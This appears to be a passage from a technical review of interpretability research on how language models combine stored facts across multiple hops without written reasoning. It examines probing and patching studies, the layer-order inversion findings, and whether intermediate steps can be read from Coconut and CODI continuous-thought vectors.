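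A stricter evaluation excludes questions whose first and last entities might have appeared together in the training text, as well as questions a model can get right by guessing the most common answer. This requires searching the training data, which companies rarely publish, so researchers search other large text collections instead. On the remaining questions, models combine facts far more reliably when the bridge entity is a country than when it is a year, a difference that an average over all question types can hide.

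The swap experiment partly tests whether the models rely on shortcuts. A direct link from the Eiffel Tower to the euro would not produce the answer "Renminbi" after China replaces France. The high success rates therefore suggest that the models could use the bridge entity, even if a shortcut also supported the original answer.

### Models trained on invented facts

Researchers can rule out shortcuts more thoroughly by inventing the facts and controlling everything the model reads. Yao, Du and colleagues, whose depth theorem the first section described, did this with 500 invented people and 20 relations such as "instructor" and "teacher". They arranged the people in five groups, with each relation leading from a person in one group to a person in the next. They trained the model on every individual fact and a sample of multi-hop questions with answers, such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor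 of Jennifer?" They then tested it on questions it had not seen.

GPT-2-style models reached 100% accuracy on questions with two, three and four hops, but they needed far more training questions for the longer ones. They learned two hops from 20,000 questions. To get above 80% accuracy, they needed ten times as many for three hops and a hundred times as many for four. With only 20,000 questions, accuracy was 2.5% on three hops and 2.0% on four.

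The main cause was the number of possible combinations of relations, which grows from 20² for two-hop questions to 20⁴ for four-hop questions. When Yao, Du and colleagues allowed only one relation at each of the first two hops, the model learned four-hop questions from the original number of examples. Teaching two-hop questions first, then three-hop and then four-hop, also reduced the number of examples needed from a hundred times the original to five times.

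They then examined the model that had learned four hops. Linear probes could read all three bridge entities and the answer at the last position of the prompt, where chance accuracy was 1%, but did poorly at the other positions. To test whether the model used these entities, the researchers replaced the state at the last position of one question with the state from the same position of another. The two questions had the same entity at every hop but one.

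This design avoids a problem with ordinary patching, where transplanting a state has an effect at every layer that carries the information, even if that layer does nothing else with it. Suppose the two questions have different first bridge entities but the same second one. Before the model has looked up the second entity, the transplanted state makes it start from the wrong first entity. After the lookup, the state already contains the right second entity, so the wrong first one no longer matters. The effect should therefore disappear once the model has looked up the second entity.

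The results matched this prediction. Changing the first entity had its strongest effect at layer 1 and little effect higher up. Changing the second mattered mainly at layers 2 and 3, and the effects of changing the third and fourth followed in deeper layers. This is the clearest evidence of lookup in order, and the only evidence here for more than two hops. The small model performed every hop at the last position, while in Biran and colleagues' account the pretrained models seemed to resolve the first hop at the subject, though the order of layers may still be similar.

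### Why knowing both facts may not be enough

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, tested what happens when a model has learned a fact but its training included no two-hop questions that use it. They trained an eight-layer model on 40,000 invented facts about 2,000 entities. The two-hop questions in its training used 95% of these facts, and the other 5% appeared only as single facts.

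| First fact | Second fact | Standard model, after long training | Model that runs shared layers twice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | Perfect | 100 |
| Unpractised | Practised | Clear improvement, late in training | 97 |
| Practised | Unpractised | Near chance | 97 |
| Unpractised | Unpractised | Near chance | 84 |

The standard model thus had trouble mainly with the second hop. Using the logit lens, Zhang and colleagues found that the bridge entity had a high probability by layer 5 at the position of the first relation. The final answer gained probability from layer 5 upwards at the position of the second relation. These readings fit the layer-order hypothesis and suggest why the model failed. When the model sees a single fact, it can retrieve the answer in the lower layers and use the upper ones only to turn that answer into an output. An unpractised fact would then be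 available only in the lower layers, but the model needs it in the upper ones for the second hop.

To test this, they trained layers 5 and above on the unpractised facts, using hidden states instead of words as input. Accuracy on the failing questions rose substantially, although the extra training included no two-hop questions. In another version, the bottom four and top four layers shared weights, so the model passed its hidden states through one set of layers twice. This made facts from the first pass available again in the second and produced the accuracies in the table's last column. On two-hop questions in natural language, a model with the same design answered 79% correctly when only the second fact was unpractised and 66% when both were. These interventions support Biran and colleagues' explanation more directly than back-patching does, though in a much smaller model.

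Zhang and colleagues also asked why the model could use practised second facts after an unpractised first one. They proposed that it learns to represent an entity the same way regardless of which fact led to it. In the earlier example, the model should represent John Lennon the same way whether the prompt asks for the performer of "Imagine" or the father of Sean Lennon. To test this, they replaced the bridge entity's layer 5 state with one from another fact that leads to the same entity, and checked whether the model still gave the right answer.

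Early in training, the replacement usually failed. It began to work with states from practised facts at about the time the model learned to answer new questions made from practised facts. Later, it began to work with states from unpractised facts, as the model improved on questions that start with an unpractised fact. Random noise in the same place lowered accuracy, so the model wasn't ignoring that position.

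The match between these curves is partly expected. A token can't attend to later tokens, so the state at the first relation is the same whether or not a second relation follows. Inserting the layer 5 state from an unpractised fact is therefore almost the same as asking a question that begins with that fact. The experiment shows that the upper layers learn to use bridge entities from different facts, but it doesn't separately establish that this alignment causes the better accuracy.

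The distinction between practised and unpractised facts may also help explain the fine-tuning results in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. During pretraining, the model has probably seen a real fact in many contexts, some of which required building on it. It has had no such practice with two invented facts that appear only during fine-tuning.

### Accuracy without written reasoning in 2026 models

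Two-hop reasoning can be hard for models even when all the facts are in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which a model reads the birth years of three people, reads that three others each share a birth year with one of them, and must give the birth year of someone in the second group. No model reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing, including transformers with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens.

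Larger models can do better, but their accuracy falls quickly as chains get longer. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with reasoning switched off. On questions that required recalling real facts, they got 37% to 64% right at two hops and at most 12% at four or more, although they could recall each fact. When the prompt supplied the facts under invented names, mixed with 16 similar chains, all three models got at least 94% right at up to three hops. At six hops, Kimi scored 29% and the other two fell to chance.

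One would expect this difference if stored facts are tied to particular layers. Attention can pick up a fact from the prompt at many layers, while a fact in the weights is available only at the layers that hold it. But location can't be the only difficulty, because on synthetic graphs the same three models named a direct neighbour of the starting point 99% to 100% of the time and a point two steps away only 9% to 40% of the time.

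OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seems to go further. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, by Subramani, compares it with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 hand-written prompts. Both models had to answer immediately, and OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens. Four of the prompts involve a city whose airport is named after an inventor. They ask for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname, and they differ in how they identify the city.

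| How the prompt identifies the city | Astra (%) | Sol (%) | Samples per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, by name | 100 | 30 | 20 |
| The national capital furthest down the Danube | 70 | 0 | 50 |
| The same, but "the longest river flowing through Ulm" | 62 | 4 | 50 |
| The same, but Einstein's birth city in place of Ulm | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Subramani estimates that Astra can handle roughly four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for Sol. He calls the study unsystematic and warns that the hop counts in his charts may be off by one. The comparison rests on only 24 questions, despite the 540 answers from each model, because repeated samples of one prompt provide little evidence about other prompts. He thinks Astra probably takes most of the steps, but accuracy alone can't confirm this.

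The experiments on hidden states cover much less capable models. Biran and colleagues examined models of up to 70 billion parameters, but only on two-hop questions. Yao, Fang and colleagues reported entity swaps for two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The only evidence for lookup in order over three or four hops comes from a small model trained on data about invented people. The account of practised and unpractised facts comes mainly from an eight-layer model.

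Even the general pattern in these findings may not apply to Astra. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), Astra is a looped transformer, which runs some of its layers more than once. Subramani suggests that looping may explain Astra's advantage, because the model gets several chances to retrieve facts from early layers. In a looped model, one group of layers could perform the first hop on one pass and the second hop on the next.

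## Can the final answer be readable before the intermediate one?

If a model must find John Lennon before it can find his spouse, Lennon should be readable in a lower layer than Yoko Ono. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this order on longer chains and report in *Layer-Order Inversion* that it can reverse. They define an inversion as a case where the final answer becomes decodable at the question's last token in the same layer as a bridge entity does at the subject (the entity that the question names), or in a lower one.

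Their questions came from a collection that Zhong, Wu and colleagues introduced in *MQuAKE* (2023) to test whether editing a fact in a model also changes its answers to questions that depend on that fact. It has more than 9,000 questions of two to four hops. *Knowledge Graph Enhanced Large Language Model Editing* (2024) gives a three-hop example, asking for the head of state of the country where Betty Carter's music genre began. The chain runs from Betty Carter to jazz, to the United States, and to its president.

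Liu and colleagues used GPT-J-6B, which has 28 layers, and Llama 3 8B, which has 32. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered correctly and for which it also answered every single-hop question in the chain correctly. They applied the same Patchscope as Biran and colleagues at the last token of the subject and the last token of the question, and recorded the earliest layer at which each entity appeared in the generated text.

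### The average earliest layers

The table gives the averages before any filtering.

| Model | Hops | Questions answered correctly | First bridge entity at subject | First bridge entity at last token | Answer at last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 2 | 233 | 4.35 | 7.81 | 8.38 |
| GPT-J | 3 | 133 | 3.60 | 9.91 | 5.05 |
| GPT-J | 4 | 42 | 5.37 | 13.00 | 9.47 |
| Llama 3 | 2 | 609 | 4.61 | 11.81 | 10.11 |
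| Llama 3 | 3 | 330 | 4.08 | 17.75 | 4.64 |
| Llama 3 | 4 | 275 | 5.61 | 19.43 | 4.24 |

On two-hop questions, Llama 3 shows the expected order, with the bridge entity readable at the subject at layer 4.61 and the answer at the last token at layer 10.11. On four-hop questions, the answer is readable at layer 4.24, before the first bridge entity at layer 5.61. If the model had no representation of the first bridge entity below layer 5, it could not have computed an answer at layer 4 from that entity, because information only moves from lower layers to higher ones within a forward pass.

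But this is the only row in which the answer comes before the first bridge entity at the subject. In GPT-J, the answer comes 4.0 layers later on two-hop questions, 1.5 on three-hop questions and 4.1 on four-hop questions. Liu and colleagues describe the inversion as growing stronger with the number of hops, which is true of Llama 3 but not of GPT-J.

The two models agree better at the last token. On four-hop questions, the three bridge entities and the answer first appear there at layers 13.00, 11.68, 10.27 and 9.47 in GPT-J, and at 19.43, 13.18, 6.08 and 4.24 in Llama 3. In both models, this is exactly the reverse of the chain's order. The reversal doesn't rule out step-by-step lookup. If the model resolves the early hops at the subject, the last token may need only the latest result and may never represent the first one clearly. On two-hop questions, Biran and colleagues had also found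 that the answer appears slightly before the bridge entity at this position in Llama 3 8B.

Even the four-hop row for Llama 3 is only a partial reversal, because the third bridge entity, from which the model would look up the answer, is readable at the subject at layer 4.06, just before the answer appears at the last token.

### Filtered results and individual questions

States from shallow layers often produce arbitrary text, and Liu and colleagues warn that such text can name a common country or city that happens to be in the chain. They therefore repeated the analysis with only the 10% of generated texts most similar to the question, selected either across the whole dataset or separately for each question. Milder filters had changed the results little.

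On four-hop questions, Llama 3's answer was still readable before the first bridge entity after filtering, but the gap was smaller. The answer appeared at layer 5.76 and the bridge entity at 5.93 with filtering across the dataset, and at 5.10 and 5.88 with filtering within each question. In GPT-J, where the answer already appeared after the first bridge entity on these questions, filtering also moved the answer later relative to the bridge entity, widening the gap from about four layers to about seven. The answer appeared at 11.93 and the bridge entity at 4.89 with filtering across the dataset, and at 11.57 and 4.58 with filtering within each question.

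At the subject, filtering also brought the order closer to that of the reasoning chain. In Llama 3's three-hop questions, the answer appeared at layer 2.63 in the unfiltered readings, before both bridge entities. After filtering within each question, the two bridge entities appeared at layers 4.67 and 6.68, and the answer at 6.79. Because removing the least relevant texts moved the answer about four layers later, its early appearance was probably due to chance in many of the questions.

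The filters remove random text but can't rule out a good guess. A text about an American president resembles a question about a head of state whether or not the model has identified which country the question refers to.

Each average also covers only the questions in which the Patchscope found that entity. For Llama 3, Liu and colleagues therefore took each question in which it found both the first bridge entity at the subject and the answer at the last token, and compared the two.

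| Hops | Questions with both found | Answer earlier (%) | Same layer (%) | Bridge entity earlier (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 258 | 37.2 | 5.4 | 57.4 |
| 3 | 185 | 46.0 | 12.9 | 41.1 |
| 4 | 116 | 69.8 | 10.4 | 19.8 |

This is stronger evidence than the averages. The 95% confidence interval for four hops, 61.0% to 77.4%, is well above the one for two hops, 31.5% to 43.3%, so a few extreme questions can't explain the trend. But the intervals assume that the questions are independent, which makes them too narrow if many questions share an answer.

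The first row is harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues report no inversion in two-hop questions, which is true of the averages, but the answer came first in more than a third of the individual questions. Either direct access to the answer is common even with two hops, or noise in the readout often reverses the order. For three hops, the two orders are about equally likely.

### Broad recall followed by selection

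Liu and colleagues explain the inversion with what they call probabilistic recall and extraction. They extend Geva and colleagues' account of how models answer single-fact questions, in which feed-forward blocks in the shallower layers recall information about an entity and attention in the deeper layers extracts the part that answers the question. In their version, the shallow blocks recall many candidates at once, including entities from later hops, each with some probability.

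Recall depends on both the hidden state that a block receives from the layer below and the text so far. A hidden state that represents jazz makes the United States more likely to be recalled. By the last token of the example, the model has also processed "head of state", "country", "music genre" and "Betty Carter", and together these may lead it to recall an American president without identifying the genre as jazz. Deeper attention layers then strengthen the candidate that fits the question.

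They write the probability of the answer as a sum over routes. In simplified form,

P(answer) ≈ P(stepwise route) × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ + P(direct route) × d + other routes,

where pᵢ is the probability that hop i succeeds given the previous entity, and d is the probability of the answer on the direct route.

Under this formula, longer chains might favour inversion because the stepwise route succeeds less often with each added hop. Suppose that each hop succeeds with probability 0.8, that d is 0.5, and that the model is equally likely to take either route. The stepwise route then succeeds with probability 0.64 over two hops and contributes more than the direct route, but over four hops its probability falls to 0.41 and it contributes less. This assumes that d stays the same as the question gets longer, although a longer description could also weaken the direct association.

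Several of their observations fit this account. At the last token, the answer becomes much more readable in the deepest layers, as expected if attention selects it there. When a model knew every fact but got the full question wrong, the answer was less readable at both positions, and in the deep layers it often did not stand out from the bridge entities. However, a stepwise model that failed at some hop would produce the same pattern.

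They also compared hidden states at the subject of the full question with hidden states from its single-hop questions. With increasing depth, the states became less similar to those from the first-hop question and more similar to those from later-hop questions. Part of this trend is expected because the first-hop question names the same subject as the full question, so the two start with the same input at that token and can only become less similar. The later-hop questions name different subjects and so start from different inputs.

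Liu and colleagues argue that their account also explains why written reasoning helps, since each written entity adds to the text that guides recall. They consider this benefit hard to explain if a model works through the hops layer by layer. But a stepwise model would benefit too, because once it has written "jazz", it can start the next lookup from the bottom layer. They also reinterpret back-patching as a way to strengthen recall that was too weak in the shallow layers. Neither phenomenon distinguishes the two accounts. Since the formula includes the stepwise route, it is compatible with almost any order of readings unless one can predict when each route will dominate.

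### The corruption experiment

Readings alone can't show whether the early answer contributes to the output, so Liu and colleagues also intervened on the hidden states. They avoided causal tracing because adding noise to the subject changes which routes the model is likely to take, so the effect of restoring a state is measured in a computation that differs from the normal one. Instead, they left the question intact and inserted corrupted states into the clean run, focusing on the last token.

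Corrupting one route at a time makes sense, but it is a poor way to test their own hypothesis. If either route is enough to produce the answer, this method can miss both, because the intact route still produces it. The same problem arises with two copies of an intermediate result.

A large effect would also be ambiguous. In a shallow layer, the state at the last token may hold the question's relations, the type of answer required and perhaps a first guess at the answer, and corruption damages all of these at once. To test for the answer itself, an experimenter could replace the layer 4 state with the one from a question that has the same wording but a different subject. If the model then gave the other question's answer, the replacement state would have carried either that answer or the information that determines it. Swapping states between questions that share a subject and bridge entities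 but end in different relations would help to separate these two possibilities.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their claims about attention are mostly a hypothesis and that they tested only relatively small models.

### Could a noisy readout produce the inversion?

Four dependent lookups need at least four successive blocks, and each layer has two. A four-hop answer at layer 4 is therefore possible in principle, but the model would have to read the subject's name and finish the whole chain in about an eighth of its depth.

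Other measurements make it implausible that Llama 3 8B could work out a four-hop answer in 4 layers. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) applied the tuned lens to single facts from the same dataset, such as the location of the Statue of Liberty, which need only one hop. In the same model, one-token answers first appeared around layer 20, and the first token of longer answers around layer 25.

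Much of the difference must come from the readouts. The tuned lens shows which token the model is about to produce, and Gupta and colleagues recorded when the correct token reached a given rank. A Patchscope succeeds if one of several sampled texts names the entity. Ghandeharioun and colleagues warn that the target run can add information that wasn't in the original state. For example, a state from layer 4 that holds only "jazz" and "country" could become "the United States" during that run.

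Guesses are also most common in shallow layers. In Pythia 6.9B, Gupta and colleagues found that the ten most frequent tokens made up more than 75% of the top predictions at the first layer, but only about a third at the last. About 80% of those early predictions changed before the last layer, and Llama 3 8B behaved similarly. The frequent tokens are mostly words like "the", not names, but the same tendency could favour well-known entities over obscure ones.

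If the answer is a more common entity than the bridge entity, that alone is enough to make it appear first in the readout. Suppose that neither is present in the hidden states, but at each of 32 layers the readout returns the answer by chance 20% of the time and the bridge entity 5% of the time. The answer would first appear at about layer 5 on average, and the bridge entity at about layer 12. Among questions where both appeared, the answer would come first in about 74%, close to the 69.8% that Liu and colleagues measured for four hops.

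These rates are invented, and real errors at neighbouring layers are not independent. Noise could explain the trend with hop count only if it also affected the answers to longer questions more, which could happen if longer chains more often end in well-known entities. Searching the same texts for answers of the same type from other questions would give the actual rates.

Comparing across positions is right for the account of Biran and colleagues, in which the subject's position supplies the bridge entity to the last token. But it adds another uncertainty, because the Patchscope may not work equally well at both positions. If the Patchscope detects entities more easily at the last token, the answer can appear to come first even when the bridge entity was already present.

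The sample sizes matter most for GPT-J, whose four-hop averages come from at most 42 questions, and from fewer for any entity that the Patchscope sometimes missed. The absence of an inversion there is therefore weak evidence, as is the reversed order at its last token.

### Direct associations

The inversion may also be real, because the model may not have followed the chain. Biran and colleagues used a filter against shortcuts, but Liu and colleagues describe no such filter. They required the model to know every fact in the chain, but a model can know them all and still answer by association.

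Their accuracy figures give some reason to suspect this. On questions for which it could recall every fact, Llama 3 answered 59% correctly at two hops and 41% at both three and four. If it were following the chain, a fourth step should normally lower accuracy. In the ImplicitHop tests, more recent models could also recall each fact, but they answered at most 12% of questions correctly at four or more hops. The questions differ, so the comparison is loose, but Llama 3's figure suggests that many of the four-hop MQuAKE questions are easy to guess. The accuracy of GPT-J, the model without an inversion at the subject, fell steadily from 44% at two hops to 27% at three and 19% at four.

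Liu and colleagues sorted the questions into those where the model got everything right, those where it got only the full question wrong, and those where it got both the full question and at least one fact wrong. These groups leave out questions that the model answered correctly despite getting one of the facts wrong. Such answers would help to settle this because they are the clearest sign of a shortcut. The groups contain 2,877 questions for GPT-J and 3,428 for Llama 3. If both models received the same questions, at least 551 of GPT-J's were left out, more than the 408 it got entirely right, though there may have been other reasons to exclude them.

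Liu and colleagues might not regard this as an objection, since their formula includes a direct route. They also cite an earlier experiment in which models still answered some multi-hop questions after researchers had removed the knowledge needed for the first hop. But if a model takes a purely direct route, it doesn't use jazz or the United States to reach its answer, and a search for intermediate results that finds them has found only by-products.

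### What the inversion rules out

Biran and colleagues studied only two-hop questions. They expected longer questions to involve similar mechanisms but acknowledged that other pathways probably exist. The results for Llama 3 count against a general rule that bridge entities become readable in order, followed by the answer. They also undermine using that order as a test, since a model can answer correctly when the entities and answer become readable out of order.

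These results don't show that models ignore bridge entities. In the small model that Yao, Du and colleagues trained on invented facts, interventions showed that the model looked up four hops in order. That evidence doesn't depend on which layer first gives a successful readout.

Experiments on pretrained models provide similar evidence. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026), researchers replaced the hidden state at the end of the first-hop description with a representation of the bridge entity. The second hop began to use it in the middle layers, and an entity inserted later came too late to affect the answer. On MQuAKE, the researchers fine-tuned models on changed facts and then put the old bridge entity back. In models that had stored the new entity in a form the second hop could use, the score for combining facts fell from 0.51–0.53 to 0.12–0.31. Because the facts had just been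 changed, the models couldn't have learned a direct link to the new answer from their original training text. They might rely less on the bridge entity for unchanged questions.

Some attention heads also seem to be involved specifically when a model has to infer the bridge entity. *Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) finds them by comparing three questions about the same chain: one that asks for the bridge entity, one that asks for the final answer without naming the bridge entity, and one that asks for the final answer and names the bridge entity. It selects heads that matter for the first two questions but not the third. For a Korean question about the capital of tennis player Rod Laver's country, a Patchscope on the layer containing one such head returned "Australia". The Patchscope reads the whole layer, so this result doesn't prove that the head carried the name.

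A model that follows the chain should also use its later layers more as the number of hops grows. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) found no sign of this on MQuAKE, which fits direct recall. But they used only 20 questions for each number of hops and averaged over every token of the generated answer. Later tokens need less depth. For three-token answers in Pythia 6.9B, Gupta and colleagues found that the first token emerged around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. Averaging over all the tokens could therefore hide greater use of later layers for the first. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) uses stories about family relations, in which the number of steps varies systematically and every answer is a single token, and its results partly disagree with those of Csordás and colleagues.

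## Can steps be read from models trained to reason in vectors?

The models in the inversion study were trained to predict text, not to work through a question in internal steps. Coconut and CODI are training methods that aim to teach this. A model trained with either method produces several continuous thoughts, which are vectors it feeds back to itself in place of written tokens, and then answers. Intermediate results are easier to look for in these models because a researcher can start with about six marked positions instead of every word of the prompt.

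### How Coconut and CODI learn from written steps

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced Coconut, which changes what the model receives as its next input:

ordinary generation: next input = e(chosen token),

Coconut: next input = h(L, t),

where e gives a token's input vector and h(L, t) is the hidden state after the last layer at the current position. One marker opens this latent phase and another closes it, after which the model writes its answer.

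Training starts from problems with written solutions. Suppose a team starts with 3 members and recruits 5 more, and then every member recruits 2 further people. The written steps are 3 + 5 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16 and 8 + 16 = 24. Coconut replaces them from the front, one stage at a time:

- Stage 0: the model writes all three steps and the answer.
- Stage 1: it produces a vector, then writes the last two steps and the answer.
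- Stage 2: it produces two vectors, then writes the last step and the answer.
- Stage 3: it produces three vectors, then writes only the answer.

Some versions use two vectors for each step. Only the remaining text counts towards the training loss, so the vectors have no direct target. Hao and colleagues stress that training rewards a vector for helping to predict later steps rather than for compressing the step it replaced. In the team problem these two goals nearly coincide, because at stage 1 the model has to write 8 × 2 = 16 directly after the vector, which is easier if the vector holds 8.

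Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, replaced the stages with a single round of training in which one model is both teacher and student. As the teacher, it learns to write the steps and then the answer. As the student, it produces six vectors and then the answer. The training loss is

L = α · L_teacher + β · L_student + γ · L_align.

The first two terms penalise wrong text. The third is the distance between the teacher's and the student's hidden states, averaged over all layers, at the colon in "The answer is:". It pulls the student's states towards the teacher's, not the other way round.

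Shen and colleagues leave the last written step out of the training data because the teacher could otherwise copy 24 from "8 + 16 = 24" to the colon. In the team problem, CODI's teacher therefore writes 8 and 16 but reaches 24 only in the answer.

On GSM8k, a standard set of school arithmetic problems, the smallest GPT-2 model got 43.7% right with CODI and 34.1% with Coconut. The same model got 44.1% right when trained to write out its steps and 19.1% when trained on answers alone.

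### Does the model need the vectors?

The gap between 43.7% and 19.1% doesn't show that the vectors help the model compute its answers. Unlike the answer-only model, the CODI model was also trained on written solutions, which may have improved its weights enough to explain the difference.

A fairer comparison uses one model that can answer directly, write its steps first or produce vectors first. A control marker after the question selects the mode, and all three modes share the same weights and training data. Researchers ran this test in December 2025 with CODI on Llama 3.2 1B. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) repeated it and extended it to Coconut and GPT-2. The table gives accuracy on GSM8k.

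| Model | Direct answer (%) | Written steps (%) | Vectors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CODI, Llama 3.2 1B (December 2025) | 36.7 | 42.1 | 41.6 |
| CODI, Llama 3.2 1B (Dilgren and Wiegreffe) | 36.1 | 53.6 | 33.7 |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 27.8 | 37.2 | 33.7 |
| Coconut, Llama 3.2 1B | 29.2 | 59.4 | 30.1 |
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 22.4 | 41.3 | 22.1 |

In the December experiment, the vectors added 4.9 points to the accuracy of direct answers, far less than the roughly 25-point gap Shen and colleagues had found between separately trained models. The gain was larger on simpler multi-step arithmetic (from 67.8% to 83.3%) and absent on common-sense questions. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained the same kind of model, it did 2.4 points worse with vectors than without them. With 1,319 test questions, that difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that the vectors help.

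These results may understate what vectors can do, because learning three modes at once seems to have made the models worse at using them. In all four of Dilgren and Wiegreffe's combinations, the three-mode model was less accurate with vectors than a model trained with the standard version of the method, by 5.6 to 22.3 points. The gap was largest for CODI on Llama 3.2 1B, where the standard model scored 56.0% and the three-mode model 33.7%. The test is fair to direct answers, but it uses a weaker latent reasoner than the one most researchers study.

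Dilgren and Wiegreffe also forced the standard models to answer after zero to five latent vectors and compared each answer with the one given after all six. On GSM8k, Coconut on GPT-2 needed an average of 69% of its vectors before its answer stopped changing, and CODI on GPT-2 needed 54%. On Llama 3.2 1B, Coconut needed 23% and CODI 38%. The models therefore use some of their vectors for arithmetic, but rarely all of them.

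On two sets of logic puzzles, PrOntoQA and ProsQA, the figure never exceeded 4%, and for Coconut it was essentially zero. The models almost always gave the same answer without any vectors.

Hao and colleagues created ProsQA to demonstrate an advantage of continuous thoughts. In one puzzle, Tom is a bompus, every bompus is a wumpus and every wumpus is a zhorpus, so Tom is a zhorpus. But every bompus is also a boompus, a timpus and an impus. A model that writes out its steps has to choose one of the four, while a vector could represent all of them until the model rules out the dead ends. Hao and colleagues concluded that Coconut searches several paths in parallel like this. With GPT-2, Coconut solved 97.0% of the puzzles, compared with 77.5% for written steps.

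Part of their evidence was that accuracy rose with the number of vectors. But the model wrote out the steps that vectors had not replaced, so more vectors also meant less writing, and writing may itself have caused errors. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's three-mode Coconut model on GPT-2 solved 88.2% of the puzzles when it wrote its steps, and 94.2% both when it answered directly and when it used vectors. Accuracy could therefore rise as the model writes less, even if the vectors contribute nothing.

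An answer-only GPT-2 model scored 76.0% on ProsQA, so most of Coconut's advantage seems to come from training on written solutions. Some may come from longer training, since the three-mode model made twice as many passes over the data. Dilgren and Wiegreffe point out that the models might still search, either while they process the prompt or when vectors are available. A model with two ways to reach an answer can use its vectors when it has them and still pass the early-stopping test without them. But if a model doesn't need its vectors, its high accuracy isn't evidence that it searches inside them.

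### Reading and swapping intermediate values

Arithmetic is therefore the better place to look for steps. The December 2025 experiment used 1,000 three-step problems, including the team problem, to examine its CODI model. Each problem fills one of 20 templates with numbers from 1 to 10.

They applied the logit lens to each vector. The third showed 8 and the fifth showed 16, both with high probability, and the same positions held the intermediate values across the whole set. Most of the other readings were hard to interpret. The final answer, 24, did not appear in the vectors, as expected, since the training data omitted the last step. The intermediate values were also highly probable in problems that the model got wrong, which suggests that many of its errors arise when it combines the two values, not earlier.

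To test whether the model uses these values, the researchers replaced one vector at a time with an average over other problems. Replacing the third or fifth vector clearly lowered accuracy when the average came from problems with different intermediate values, but had no effect when those problems had the same values, so little else in those two vectors seems to matter for the answer. Neither replacement had an effect at the other positions.

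They then replaced vectors and predicted the specific wrong answer each change would produce. For example, if the fifth vector represents 16 and they replace it with one that represents 20, the model should add 8 and 20 and answer 28. The model gave the predicted answer far more often than it did after a random replacement, even when the new vector came from problems with a different template. This is the same kind of evidence as replacing France with China in the currency question, but here the researchers knew in advance which position to change.

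The model still did not give the predicted answer very often. The prompt still contained 3, 5 and 2, so the model could recompute 16. Changing only one of two sources can understate that source's importance, as with two copies of an intermediate result.

The researchers therefore averaged the prompt's hidden states over 50 sets of numbers for each template, which preserved the type of problem but obscured the specific values. The model then almost never answered correctly. Putting back the original vectors raised accuracy to about 20%, compared with 55% on normal prompts. Vectors from other problems with the same intermediate values worked equally well, but vectors with different values did not help.

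The two values can therefore be enough to produce the right answer, but they weren't enough in most of the problems that the model normally solves. The model seems to use the vectors and the prompt together. All the templates require exactly three steps, so the experiment doesn't show that the third vector would hold the first result in a problem with a different structure.

### Searching for a whole chain of steps

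Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for complete solutions in problems of one to eight steps. They applied the logit lens to the last layer at each vector position, kept the ten highest-scoring tokens, and searched backwards from the answer. To find "30 + 40 = 70", for example, they checked whether 30 and 40 appeared at earlier positions, and then looked for the numbers that produce 30 and 40.

The problem in their published example is to find how long Carmen spent on 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. In Coconut on GPT-2, the top tokens at the first position included 3 and 10, and the top token at the second was 30. The fourth position included 5 and 8, the top token at the fifth was 40, and the seventh had 70. In this example, you can read almost the whole solution from left to right, except for the operators, which the vectors rarely encode.

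Such complete readings were common only in Coconut on GPT-2. When every number had to come from the vectors, the search found at least one valid solution for 65% of that model's correct answers, but for only 8% to 17% in the other three models. Those models generally encoded results but not the numbers that went into them. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe also accepted numbers from the question, the figures rose to 93% for Coconut on GPT-2 and 65% to 71% for the others. For comparison, they searched for five solutions of the same length from other problems and found at least one in only 2% to 8% of cases.

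The control makes it unlikely that the top ten tokens contain enough numbers to match anything, but it favors the correct solution. The correct solution's starting numbers are in the question, so the search doesn't need to find them in the vectors, while a solution from another problem usually starts from numbers that aren't in the question. When the model answers a one-step problem correctly, the search is guaranteed to succeed even if the vectors hold no information. A stricter control would use wrong calculations on the same numbers, such as 10 × 5 = 50 and 3 × 8 = 24 in Carmen's case.

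The search found a valid solution in only 24% to 36% of wrong answers, which Dilgren and Wiegreffe take as further evidence that the models follow the expected steps when they succeed. But part of the gap between correct and wrong answers comes from the method. The search begins by looking for the correct answer among the top ten tokens at the answer position. That token is always present when the model answers correctly, but it was present for only 46.5% to 56.0% of wrong answers. Among the wrong answers that passed this check, the search must have found a full solution in between 43% and 77%. Models that answer wrongly may therefore represent the right steps more often than 24% to 36% of the time.

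Dilgren and Wiegreffe also developed a method that doesn't require a known solution. It has three steps:

1. Take the highest-scoring whole number at each vector position as a result, and list the calculations that could produce it from the question's numbers, earlier results or numbers at the previous position.
2. For each candidate calculation, change one of the numbers it depends on in the question and check whether the reading changes to the new result. Do this with three different changes.
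3. Work backwards from the answer and join the calculations that pass.

In Carmen's problem, the logit lens reading of 40 could come from 5 × 8 or from 30 + 10, and the lens alone can't show which. If the number of sudokus changes from 8 to 9, the reading should become 45 if it came from 5 × 8 and stay at 40 if it came from 30 + 10.

The test used 460 problems in which every number was different and was a single token. For Coconut on GPT-2, the method found a complete solution in 93% of correct answers when each calculation had to pass one of its three checks, 84% when it had to pass two, and 67% when it had to pass all three. The figures for wrong answers were up to 62 percentage points lower.

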